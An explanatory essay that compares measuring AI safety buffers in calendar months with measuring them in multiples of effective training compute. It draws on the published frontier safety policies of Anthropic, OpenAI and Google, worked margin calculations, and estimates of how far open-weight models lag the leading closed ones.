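# Calendar time or effective training compute: how to measure an AI safety buffer

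## What a safety buffer is and the two ways to measure it

A safety buffer is the gap that an AI developer plans to leave between a model passing a warning test and a model becoming so capable that the developer's existing precautions are no longer good enough. The idea is part of the safety policies that the companies building the most capable AI models have published since September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the non-profit METR, covers twelve of these policies. Nine contain capability thresholds (a typical one is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon), nine contain some schedule for testing, and eight contain conditions under which the company would halt development.

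Developers have stated the size of the buffer in two units. The simpler one is calendar time, the number of months between the alarm and the danger. The other is a multiple of "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods. For example, a developer might aim for an alarm that goes off when a model would still need six times its current effective compute to become dangerous.

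### Why a developer needs a margin

Developers need a safety buffer because they can't measure capability continuously or install safeguards immediately. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) explains that continuous testing is impractical because developers train models in discrete sizes, stopping to evaluate one halfway through training takes effort, and serious tests are slow, partly because testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first (train it further on a narrower task). A later version of the policy (2025) allows about a month for a full round of testing and the decision that follows. The tests are also indirect. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, nobody can ethically check whether an amateur builds a bioweapon with a model's help, so testers use stand-ins such as a multiple-choice exam on synthesising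 a pathogen.

Safeguards also take time to put in place. Anthropic's 2023 list for its next safety level included security strong enough that criminal groups would be unlikely to steal the model, automated detection of misuse, and tests in which experts in each dangerous subject would spend many dozens of hours trying to misuse the model. The company warned that meeting some of its higher levels might require research breakthroughs.

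An imaginary developer makes the vocabulary easier to follow. This developer worries about one thing only, a model that can coach someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known pathogen, and its present safeguards would not hold against such a model. The capability level at which they fail is the *hazard threshold*. Put the developer's current model at 1 unit of effective compute and suppose that the hazard threshold lies at 24 units. (A real developer would not know this number, which is a large part of the trouble.)

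The developer writes a *warning evaluation*, an easier test that a model should pass at about 4 units. Passing it indicates that the model is approaching the hazard threshold. The *safety buffer* is the planned distance from that test to the threshold, 24 divided by 4, or 6x. The developer repeats the test each time effective compute has quadrupled, so the *evaluation interval* is 4x. Anthropic chose both figures in 2023 but dropped the 6x a year later. The *lead time* is the calendar time the developer needs to build and test the stronger safeguards, assumed here to be five months.

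If the tests fall at 1, 4 and 16 units, the model passes at 4 and the whole 6x buffer is still ahead. But if a test falls at 3.9 units, the model just misses the pass mark, and the next test comes at 15.6 units, where it passes easily. By then only 24 divided by 15.6, about 1.5x, is left. The *remaining margin* is the part of the buffer left when the developer notices the warning. In the worst case, it equals the safety buffer divided by the evaluation interval. If the interval is larger than the buffer, training could pass the hazard threshold between two tests.

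Even the 1.5x figure depends on a test that works. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model of this kind of testing that measures failure in two ways: the expected lag between an AI model crossing a threshold and the tests detecting it, and the probability that they never detect it. In the theoretical model, changing the test's sensitivity usually changes the probability of a complete miss much more than the expected lag. A weak warning evaluation is therefore worse than a late one, and a larger buffer is only a partial remedy.

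### From raw operations to effective compute

Effective compute starts from the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, which a developer can calculate before the run begins. For a language model, this number is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

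The same number of operations trains a more capable model each year, because researchers improve architectures and training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the rate of improvement from about 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all scored on the same few bodies of text. It fits a curve relating each model's score to its size, data and date. The computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a similar estimate for image classifiers, about nine months.

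Halving every eight months means that methods improve by a factor of about 2.8 a year. So if the developer repeats the run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations a year later with the newer methods, the result is as good as the old methods would have given with 3.4 × 10²⁴. That larger figure is the new model's effective compute: the training computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with the methods of a fixed earlier date. As a formula,

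effective compute = training operations × algorithmic multiplier.

Ho and colleagues calculate the multiplier by treating better methods as if they enlarged the model and the dataset every year, each by its own percentage. The two rates add up to the annual growth rate of effective compute from algorithms alone.

Effective compute is an older idea than the safety policies. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compares the compute used to train models in 2018 with the compute that scaled-up 2012 models would have needed to match them. It estimates that the effective compute of the largest experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still multiplies compute growth by efficiency growth in the same way, so a year with three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency is a "9×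 effective scaleup".

The single multiplier is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that might save a factor of two when training a very small model and a factor of ten when training a very large one. The multiplier also depends on what one measures. A model's effective compute is defined only relative to an earlier model and a test, which is why *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) uses phrases like "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss".

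Ho and colleagues deliberately left post-training enhancements out of the measure. These are gains that come after the main training run, from fine-tuning, better prompting, tool use or the software that lets a model act as an agent. A developer can use them to make a finished model noticeably more capable without changing the estimate for its training run.

### Three published definitions

The companies that put effective compute into their policies did not define it identically.

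Anthropic's 2023 definition is close to the one above. It describes effective compute as roughly the computation it would have taken to train the model if pretraining (the main training run) and fine-tuning techniques had not improved. Anthropic would track it by measuring how the model's capabilities scaled, for example using cross-entropy loss on a test set, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

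By the 2025 version, Anthropic had reversed the definition so that it starts from performance. An effective-compute increase of K means that a pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks by as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, related to the dangers it had in mind. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. The new definition also excluded gains from fine-tuning, which Anthropic counted separately in calendar time because it said it had no metric for them.

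The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, defines effective compute as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of its training data. Google says that 6x in effective compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is consistent with enlarging the model and the dataset in equal proportion, since six times the computation then allows √6, or about 2.45, times as much of each.

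These definitions would probably give similar answers if progress were steady and everyone used the same test, but they can diverge when progress is uneven. For example, a new training recipe might barely improve the prediction of ordinary text but make the model much better at writing code. Effective compute would then hardly change if measured by loss on general text. On a mix of datasets weighted towards coding, the same model might count as a 4x jump and trigger a full round of tests. A "6x buffer" is therefore not fully specified, and two companies quoting the same multiple may have planned for different amounts of progress.

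### Converting multiples into months

To go from one unit to the other, one needs a growth rate. Let g be the factor by which the effective compute of the most capable models rises in a year. After m months it has risen by a factor of g^(m/12). Setting that equal to a buffer of k times and taking logarithms gives

months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g),

and in the other direction a buffer of m months is worth k = g^(m/12).

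Anthropic roughly estimated g at 35 for 2018 to 2024, with a fair amount of guesswork. At that rate, a 6x buffer lasts 12 × ln(6) / ln(35), or about 6.0 months, and a 4x evaluation interval lasts about 4.7 months. Six months of growth at that rate multiplies effective training compute by about 5.9.

The time a buffer lasts grows with the logarithm of its size, so doubling the buffer from 6x to 12x does not double the time. A 12x buffer lasts about 8.4 months. To get a full year at this rate, the developer would need a 35x buffer. The alarm would then go off when the model is still a long way from dangerous, and sceptical colleagues may well call it a false alarm.

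In the lucky case, where the test falls exactly at 4 units, the imaginary developer has 6.0 months. If testing and the decision take one month, five remain, which is just enough to cover the lead time. In the unlucky case, the remaining margin is 1.5x, which lasts about 1.4 months. After a month of testing, the developer has about eleven days left for work that takes five months.

| Distance | Multiple | Months at 35x a year |
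|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer | 6x | 6.0 |
| Evaluation interval | 4x | 4.7 |
| Remaining margin, worst case | 1.5x | 1.4 |

### Two jobs for one buffer

Whether those eleven days are a disaster depends on what the buffer was for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions two purposes: the developer should have enough time to prepare its safeguards, and it should not pass the threshold by accident. These purposes place different demands on the buffer.

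Preventing overshoot depends mostly on how much more capable a model can become between one test and the next, and hardly at all on calendar time. Whether the developer takes three weeks or three years to quadruple its effective compute, the next test still comes after a 4x step, and the worst-case margin is still 1.5x. Anthropic designed its 2023 scheme to prevent overshoot. The buffer was larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue while the tests ran, and the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready when a test triggered the alarm. If a developer is really willing to pause, the buffer doesn't need to account for how long the safeguards take to build, because the developer can pause for five months or fifteen.

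Google's first framework leaned the same way. Google aimed to test at every 6x increase in effective compute and wanted its warning evaluations to trigger at least 6x before the hazard threshold, "to account for the gap between rounds of evaluation". A buffer of exactly 6x, divided by a testing interval of 6x, leaves a worst-case margin of 1x, which means no margin. In that case, a developer that stopped immediately would avoid overshooting the threshold, but the buffer would give it no time to build anything.

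Engineers need calendar time to build safeguards, because buying more chips does not make a security team work faster. Suppose progress doubled in speed, so that two years' growth came in one. Then g would be 35 squared, or 1,225, and the policy's unchanged 6x buffer would last 3.0 months, too short for the five-month lead time. A developer committed to five months would have to move its warning evaluation from about 4.4x below the hazard threshold to about 19x below.

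Much of the dispute over units depends on whether people expect the developer to stop training at the alarm. Someone who does can reasonably be content with a multiple of effective compute, since it limits how far the model can advance before anyone checks it. But if training is likely to continue, because of competition or because the evidence of danger will look ambiguous, people will want to know how many months are left. Published policies do not always make clear which of the two the company has in mind. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind reserved the right to test more often or move its alarm if the rate of progress made the safety buffer inadequate, but it did not say how large the buffer was. A later version kept that wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that version 10% for evaluation frequency and criticized Google DeepMind for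 not describing what the buffer was or what determined how often the tests ran.

The two jobs don't match the two units exactly, though. Tests take calendar time even when overshoot is the only worry. If effective compute grows 35x a year, a month of testing during which training continues uses up about 1.3x, which fits within a remaining margin of 1.5x. At double the speed, the same month uses up about 1.8x, and the model crosses the hazard threshold before the testers finish. An effective-compute trigger can also miss post-training enhancements, which can make a model more capable without a new training run. Anthropic in 2023 and Google in 2024 both addressed this by adding a second trigger, a new round of tests for every three months of such improvements.

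## The case for multiples of effective compute

Three companies wrote multiples of effective compute into their safety policies between September 2023 and May 2024, and most of the case for that unit comes from what they wrote. Their numbers are no longer current. Anthropic dropped its 6x buffer in 2024, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has replaced the company's 2023 policy, and Google DeepMind no longer states how large its buffer is. The companies' reasoning is less dated, because very little of it depends on whether the right number was 4 or 6.

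### What the three companies wrote

Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level pairs certain dangerous capabilities with the precautions they require. In September 2023 the company placed Claude 2, then its current model, at level 2, and it wrote its warning evaluations to catch a model approaching level 3. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, it had help from ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR.

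The schedule is the one that the imaginary developer copied, with a test at every 4x and a buffer of 6x, so that training could carry on while the testers worked. Most of the detail concerns what would happen when a model passed. If the level 3 precautions already existed, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they didn't, it would stop training and work out how dangerous the model really was, which could go one of three ways:

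- The test was too cautious, and the model was still more than 6x away from danger. The company would write a new test, amend the policy and resume.
- The model was close to level 3. Training would stay stopped until the precautions were in place.
- The model was already past the threshold. The company would lock down access to its weights (the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

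If everyone did their job, the company would have a model that had barely passed the test and was still slightly below the danger level. It would not train the model further until the precautions were ready. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to wait. It also thought that more dangerous models might need a tighter scheme, such as a test at every 2x increase in effective compute.

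OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later and used that shorter interval from the start. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical rather than stating a buffer as a multiple. OpenAI had to harden its security if a model would rate "high" without safeguards, and would stop developing a model that still rated "critical" with them. The gap between "high" and "critical" therefore worked as a kind of buffer, though its length was unknown.

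OpenAI also wanted to act on forecasts. In one hypothetical example, staff discover a better prompting technique and predict that the next model will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. So the company scheduled its tests by compute but measured preparation time in months. It described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary.

In May 2024, Google used 6x for both the interval between tests and the buffer. The two numbers match because, under Google's definition, a model passes when it might reach the hazard threshold before the next round of tests. The buffer therefore has to be at least as large as the interval, and Google chose the smallest buffer that satisfies this. If a model passed before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause development or find another way to keep the model below the threshold, such as a more precise test.

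### How much margin the rules guarantee

In the running example, the worst case came from a test held just before the model could pass. With b for the safety buffer and i for the evaluation interval, the general rule is:

guaranteed remaining margin = b / i.

This comes to 1.5x for Anthropic and 1x, meaning no buffer, for Google. Google wanted to be confident that its tests would trigger at least 6x early, so its real buffer might often have been larger. For OpenAI, the guarantee is half of a number that the company didn't give. The companies didn't state these guarantees, which are calculated from the intervals and buffers in their policies.

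The worst case is also not the usual one. If the point at which a model could first pass is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, measured on a logarithmic scale, the median remaining margin is b divided by the square root of i, which is considerably larger than the worst-case margin. The months in the table assume growth of 35x a year.

| Policy | Interval | Buffer | Guaranteed margin | Median margin |
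|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x (4.7 months) | 6x | 1.5x (1.4 months) | 3x (3.7 months) |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x (2.3 months) | not stated | half the buffer | about 0.7 of the buffer |
| Google, 2024 | 6x (6.0 months) | 6x | 1x (none) | 2.4x (3.0 months) |

On the same assumption, with a 4x interval and a 6x buffer, the imaginary developer would have about a 22% chance of getting its five months of building time without stopping training. If the test itself takes a month, the chance falls to about 1%. These policies therefore make sense only as plans for stopping training at the right point, because a plan to finish the safeguards while training continues would almost always fail.

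A developer that wants a larger guarantee can double the buffer or halve the interval, since either change doubles b/i. With a larger buffer, the alarm goes off when the model is further from danger, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) expressed concern about evaluations that constantly produce false alarms. A shorter interval doesn't move the alarm but requires more testing. If effective compute grows 35x a year, testing at every 4x means two or three rounds a year, and testing at every 2x means about five. If each round takes a month, five rounds keep the testers busy for nearly half the year. To reduce this workload, Anthropic suggested starting with a simple test, such as multiple choice, and running the slow tests only if the model did well on it.

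Critics at the time mostly wanted shorter intervals. Beth Barnes of ARC Evals, which had helped with Anthropic's policy, invited people to argue that 4x was too large and that a developer could "blow past the intended capability limits". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, praised OpenAI for testing at every doubling when Anthropic had committed to testing only at every second one, but admitted that thorough testing at each doubling would not be fast or cheap. Neither objected to using compute as the unit.

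thezvi had a second complaint, which matters more for the margin. He thought that OpenAI's "high" and "critical" levels were often remarkably close together. If they were less than 2x apart, a model could go from below "high" to "critical" between two tests, and the short interval wouldn't help. He wanted developers to stop while there was still no substantial risk of reaching the critical level before the next checkpoint. That is nearly the condition that Google wrote into its definition of a pass five months later.

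These margins hold only if the buffer is as large as the developer intended. A 6x buffer requires a test of the right difficulty, and Anthropic wrote only that it had "aimed" for 6x. If the test is harder than its designers think, the true distance from a pass to the hazard threshold might be 3x. With a 4x interval, the guaranteed margin would then be 0.75x, so a model could have a third more effective compute than the threshold before anyone tests it. Anthropic's scheme would still be safe if the designers had overestimated the buffer by a factor of 1.5, while Google's left no room for error. A 2x interval with a 6x buffer would have allowed for an overestimate by a factor of 3.

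Nobody seems to have measured how large such errors are. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano put the probability that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at more than 90%. He had developed the idea of these policies with ARC Evals, so he was hardly neutral, and "before an irreversible catastrophe" is a much looser standard than "6x early". Barnes basically agreed with him but emphasized how hard the testers try. She wanted them to count a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, spend about $1,000 on computing for each task, and fine-tune the model on similar tasks first.

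### Whether the buffer adjusts to faster progress

The main attraction of an effective-compute buffer is that it seems to adjust itself when progress speeds up. The companies did not set this argument out in steps, but it is easy to assemble from their policies:

1. How dangerous a model could be depends on its effective compute.
2. The developer fixes the safety buffer as a multiple of effective compute.
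3. **Therefore** the warning comes at the same distance from danger, however fast the developer is moving.

The evidence for the claim about danger comes from scaling laws. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, more training compute goes with lower loss, which tends to go with greater capability. The argument needs a stricter relationship, in which two models with the same effective compute are about equally dangerous, whether the developer reached that level with more chips or better methods. Anthropic later defined effective compute by performance, which makes this closer to true by definition, but only for the kinds of performance the developer measures. We assume for now that it holds.

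A developer can make the claim about the fixed multiple true by choosing that multiple and writing a test of the right difficulty, though writing the test is harder. The conclusion then follows. In the running example, the alarm goes off at 4 units and the hazard threshold is 24, whether effective compute grows 35x or 1,225x a year. If a research team finds a much faster training method, nobody has to rewrite the warning evaluation.

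The test dates also adjust to the pace of progress. If progress doubled in speed, a developer using a 4x interval would test twice as often. If it slowed to 4x a year, the developer would test once a year and not waste effort on models that had barely changed. The developer also doesn't need to know the growth rate to follow the rule, since it only compares each model with the last one it tested. This is an advantage because Anthropic's 35x was only a rough estimate.

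The argument does not establish that the developer will have enough time. At 1,225x a year, the model is as far from the threshold as before but covers the distance in half the time. The 6x buffer lasts three months instead of six, and the guaranteed margin of 1.5x lasts about three weeks instead of six.

The fourth line follows only if engineers' work on safeguards speeds up as much as model improvement does. The imaginary developer's five-month job would have to take two and a half months. Perhaps this would happen to some extent, since the AI tools that speed up research might also speed up security work. But the definition of effective compute doesn't guarantee it, and a developer that relies on it is making a separate bet. So when models improve faster, the buffer stays the same size in effective compute but gets shorter in months.

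### Where the time comes from

A supporter of compute multiples can accept all of this and reply that the buffer only marks where to stop, and the pause supplies the time. METR described these policies in roughly this way. A company decides which dangerous capabilities its present protections can't handle, tests for early signs of them, and stops improving its models if it can't strengthen the protections quickly enough. METR didn't specify how often to test, either in compute or in months. But it hoped that tying the halt to test results would suit both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only if the dangers showed up. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by a researcher who had moved to Anthropic, makes the same point in its title. It argues that the campaign for an AI pause had no coherent policy to propose, whereas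 RSPs were concrete.

In the unlucky case from the running example, the model passes at 15.6 units and reaches about 21 by the end of the month of testing. The developer then stops training, 3 units short of the hazard threshold, and its engineers have as long as they need to finish the safeguards.

This is probably the best argument for the compute unit, because nobody knows in advance how long some safeguards will take. METR thought that safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities might require advances in basic science that could take a "long (and hard-to-predict) time", and it suggested that a company might commit to an indefinite pause in that case. A buffer in months depends on a guess about how long the work will take, and a developer that plans for five months and needs fifteen will use up its buffer before the safeguards are ready. A developer that really will stop until they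 are ready doesn't need to guess. Christiano made a related point when a commenter doubted that even very good policies would produce more than a few years' pause. He replied that they would effectively require a much longer one if making AI systems safe turned out to be extremely difficult, though he did not know whether such a pause was feasible.

Even a developer with perfect resolve has a problem with the calendar, though, because it stops only when the test results arrive, about a month later on Anthropic's schedule. If training continues during a test that lasts t months, the model stays below the hazard threshold in the worst case only if

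g^(t/12) < b / i, or equivalently g < (b / i)^(12/t).

With a margin of 1.5x and a one-month test, the limit is 1.5¹², or about 130x a year, which is well above growth of 35x but below growth of 1,225x. If the same tests took two months, the limit would fall to about 11x a year, and the scheme could fail at the growth rate Anthropic itself had estimated.

Google guarantees a margin of 1x, so any training during the test could take the model past the threshold. Under the earlier assumption about where the pass point falls, this would happen about one time in six if testing took a month and effective compute grew at 35x a year.

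A developer can prevent overshoot by pausing the training run as soon as each test begins. A buffer equal to the interval between tests is then enough, provided the test is accurate. Google's numbers would work under this rule, but training would halt about twice a year even when the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic's buffer of 6x, compared with a test interval of 4x, in effect allowed it to keep training during tests.

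### What a developer can control

Another reason to measure the buffer in compute is that a developer can control its training runs but not the calendar. It decides how large the next run will be, can calculate the number of operations in advance, and can stop partway. A company that promises to test every six months could still begin an enormous run the day after a test and finish it before the next one is due. A promise to test at every 4x increase in effective compute applies to the run itself, however long it takes.

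For example, suppose that the last model tested took 10²⁴ operations to train. The developer now plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, with methods that have become twice as efficient. In effective compute, the new model will be 60 times the old one. Under Anthropic's rule the developer has to test when the new model reaches 4 times the old one and again at 16 times, which it can convert into operations before it switches anything on. With the multiplier of two, those points fall at 2 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Somebody can write both into the training plan. (Oddly, the finished model is only 3.75x beyond the second test, so the compute rule alone doesn't require a third. Anthropic's separate three-month trigger would have caught it.)

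Knowing the size of the run also makes planning easier. Anthropic intended to write an internal forecast before each run, including the chance that the model would reach the next safety level, although it did not treat these forecasts as binding. A team that expects a 60x jump can at least start on its safeguards before training begins.

Tests in the middle of a run have their own problems, because an unfinished model hasn't yet gone through all of its fine-tuning and its performance may not rise in step with compute. Anthropic acknowledged both problems, promised to fine-tune the unfinished model for the test, and relied on the safety buffer to cover what this missed. So the same 1.5x buffer has to cover a month of continued training, any misjudgement of the test's difficulty, and any abilities the half-trained model can't yet show, though it can't cover all three in full.

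A developer also has less control over effective compute than over the number of operations, because it may learn how efficient its new methods are only after using them. In the example, if the methods turned out to be four times as efficient instead of twice, the test planned for 4x would happen at 8x. OpenAI's extra trigger for major breakthroughs looks like a response to this, though it depends on somebody recognising the breakthrough in time. And a developer controls only its own models. METR suggested that companies might include an exception allowing them to keep scaling if others' progress became too dangerous, but such an exception would remove the pause that the compute buffer relies on.

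Governments could in principle control the growth rate as well. Christiano suggested that they might limit how fast the effective training compute of the most advanced models grows, to give society a "smoother ramp" and reduce the risk of surprises. Such a limit would also give a compute buffer a minimum length in months, which it otherwise lacks. If effective compute could grow by no more than 6x a year, a 6x buffer would last at least a year. The limit would have to be stricter to cover the worst case, in which the buffer is only Anthropic's guaranteed margin of 1.5x. The imaginary developer would need six months, one for testing and five for building. For a 1.5x margin to last that long, growth could be no faster than 2.25x a year, and Anthropic estimated the actual rate at 35x.

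## The case for months

A buffer measured in months can be compared directly with the time engineers need to build safeguards. If the work takes five months and training continues during that time, the warning has to come at least five months before the danger, however much the model improves in between.

### The lead-time argument

In steps, the argument is:

1. Building and testing stronger safeguards takes a certain number of months.
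2. The safeguards have to work by the time a model reaches the hazard threshold.
3. Development continues while the engineers work.
4. **Therefore** the developer has to notice the warning at least that many months before a model reaches the threshold.

The imaginary developer needs five months to build its safeguards and one month to run the tests and decide what to do. It also has to allow for the wait between tests, since a model might become able to pass the day after a round ends. In months these quantities simply add up:

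safety buffer ≥ lead time + testing time + evaluation interval.

If the developer tests after every 4x increase in effective compute, which takes 4.7 months at a growth rate of 35x a year, the buffer has to be 10.7 months, or about 24x. The hazard threshold is at 24 units, so the alarm would have to go off at about 1 unit, the effective compute of the model the developer already has. Testing every month would cut the buffer to seven months, or about 8x, and move the alarm to 3 units. But each round of testing takes a month, so the testers would have to start a new round as soon as they finished the last.

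Hardly anyone disputes that safeguards take months, but it is uncertain how many months and whether AI tools could shorten the work. The deadline is less clear because it differs between safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy lets training continue past the threshold once the required security is in place. Protections against misuse by customers don't have to be ready until the company releases the model, on a date it chooses. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also ties the safeguards for "high" models to release, and requires safeguards during development only for "critical" ones. The argument applies most clearly to security against theft, which can't wait for release because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

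Supporters of compute multiples mostly reject the assumption that development continues, because they expect the developer to pause.

### OpenAI's six-month example

OpenAI (2023) wrote in its first framework that many of the safeguards for "high" and "critical" models, such as hardened security, "require adequate lead time to implement". The company therefore planned an internal "preparedness roadmap", based on research into how dangerous capabilities grow with scale and on monitoring of real misuse. A forecast that a model would reach "high" was enough to require OpenAI to finish hardening its security by the time the model got there, perhaps by limiting access to a short list of named people.

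The framework's example describes how OpenAI would respond to a forecast that a better prompting technique will bring "critical" cyber risk within six months. The team responsible for the tests includes the forecast in its monthly report and asks for a fast-track decision. An internal advisory group and the chief executive agree. OpenAI then halts training of the model until it has safeguards that would bring the risk back down to "high", and it tightens security against every new kind of attacker who might want to steal the model. Monthly tests continue throughout.

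In the example, the forecast changes without anyone training a new model. The existing model's effective compute is the same, so a developer that watched only for the next doubling would have no reason to react, even though the danger is now forecast to arrive sooner. OpenAI's extra trigger for major algorithmic breakthroughs might have caught the change, if someone had counted a prompting technique as a breakthrough.

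OpenAI also stops training, so the example is not a pure case of planning by months. The company did not say how many months would be "adequate", which makes its time buffer as vague as its compute buffer. It also described its risk levels as speculative, and a forecast of when a model will reach such a level can't be very firm.

### Clocks the developer doesn't control

When a developer stops training, rival companies carry on, and other organisations still decide when to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer's safeguards prevent misuse of its own model, but not of an equally capable model on someone else's computer.

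Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, or about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This standard is lenient because the open model had to win in only 5% of the resampled comparisons. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

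Even that may be too short. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch's four-month estimate by that factor would give a gap of nearly eight months.

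Some estimates of the lag cover only hacking, the capability in OpenAI's example. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. In July 2026, AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

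These estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the cyber lag was shrinking, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly from the three months it had reported in 2025. But all of these lags are roughly as long as the safety buffers in the early policies, which limits what a pause can achieve.

Suppose the imaginary developer stops at about 21 units, after the unlucky test result, and starts on five months of safeguard work. A rival that was level with it and keeps growing at 35x a year passes the hazard threshold two weeks later. An open-weight model four months behind passes it after about four and a half months. When the developer finishes its safeguards, anyone can already download a model as dangerous as the one it was about to train. This may be too pessimistic, since open-weight developers learn partly from the leaders and might slow down if the leaders stopped. The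 pause would also still protect against accidents with the developer's own model, but it would protect against misuse in general only until an equally dangerous model was available elsewhere.

Theft creates a similar problem. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic assesses whether a model could reach a dangerous level with techniques that a moderately resourced group could use, and leaves headroom in case someone steals the model "in the months following testing" or modifies it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. A thief who copies the weights in March can apply a prompting method published in July and do more with the model, even though its pretraining compute hasn't changed. Anthropic had no good way to say how much headroom this required, and described estimating such effects as very difficult.

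Defenders also work to schedules. In late October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update containing the fixes. Attackers in this case have until that update reaches users, and that period doesn't get longer when a developer trains a smaller model.

### The adaptation buffer

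The lag between the first model with a dangerous capability and the point when that capability is widely available also gives everyone else time to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this time an "adaptation buffer" and starts it when people can clearly forecast the capability, even if no model has it yet. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whichever models are most advanced at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so restrictions on it would have to cover more and more people and would become less effective. Toner thinks governments should use the buffer to make an attack less damaging. Her examples, offered only as a sketch, include screening orders for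 synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and teaching operators of power grids and similar systems what attacks to expect.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more broadly for this sort of work to complement restrictions on what AI models can do. A developer's safety buffer ends when a model reaches the dangerous capability, but the adaptation buffer continues until the capability is widely available.

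How long that takes depends on how quickly the capability gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. An "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect" lets each of them reach a higher level for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and others follow during what the paper calls the "critical period". In the paper's notation, performance is

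p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Both make the same capability cheaper.

The paper doesn't estimate how long the critical period lasts, but a simple version is easy to calculate. If a follower spends r times less than the leader, both keep their budgets fixed, and the cost of a given performance falls by a factor of e each year, then

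months until the follower catches up = 12 × ln(r) / ln(e).

Pilz and colleagues report that the hardware available per dollar doubles about every two years. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the required computation every eight months. Together, these rates make e equal to 4. That is close to the rate in one of Pilz and colleagues' examples, an image classifier whose training cost fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by nearly 4x a year.

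| Follower's budget | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the leader's | 20 months | 11 months |
| One hundredth of the leader's | 40 months | 23 months |

If algorithmic progress doubles in speed, the critical period shrinks by a little over 40% in either case, but the DNA companies and power grids still have the same amount of work to do. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

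The actual lag looks much shorter than the table suggests. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about 11 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later. The two models score 150 and 148 on Epoch's index, a difference well within the margin of error. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, they would take about 28 months to close that gap on their own. Perhaps algorithms improved faster than that, Moonshot did more after the main training run or copied some of the leaders' methods, or Kimi K2.5 does better on public benchmarks than in real use. A government that relied on compute figures would have greatly overestimated its preparation time, and release dates would have been a better guide.

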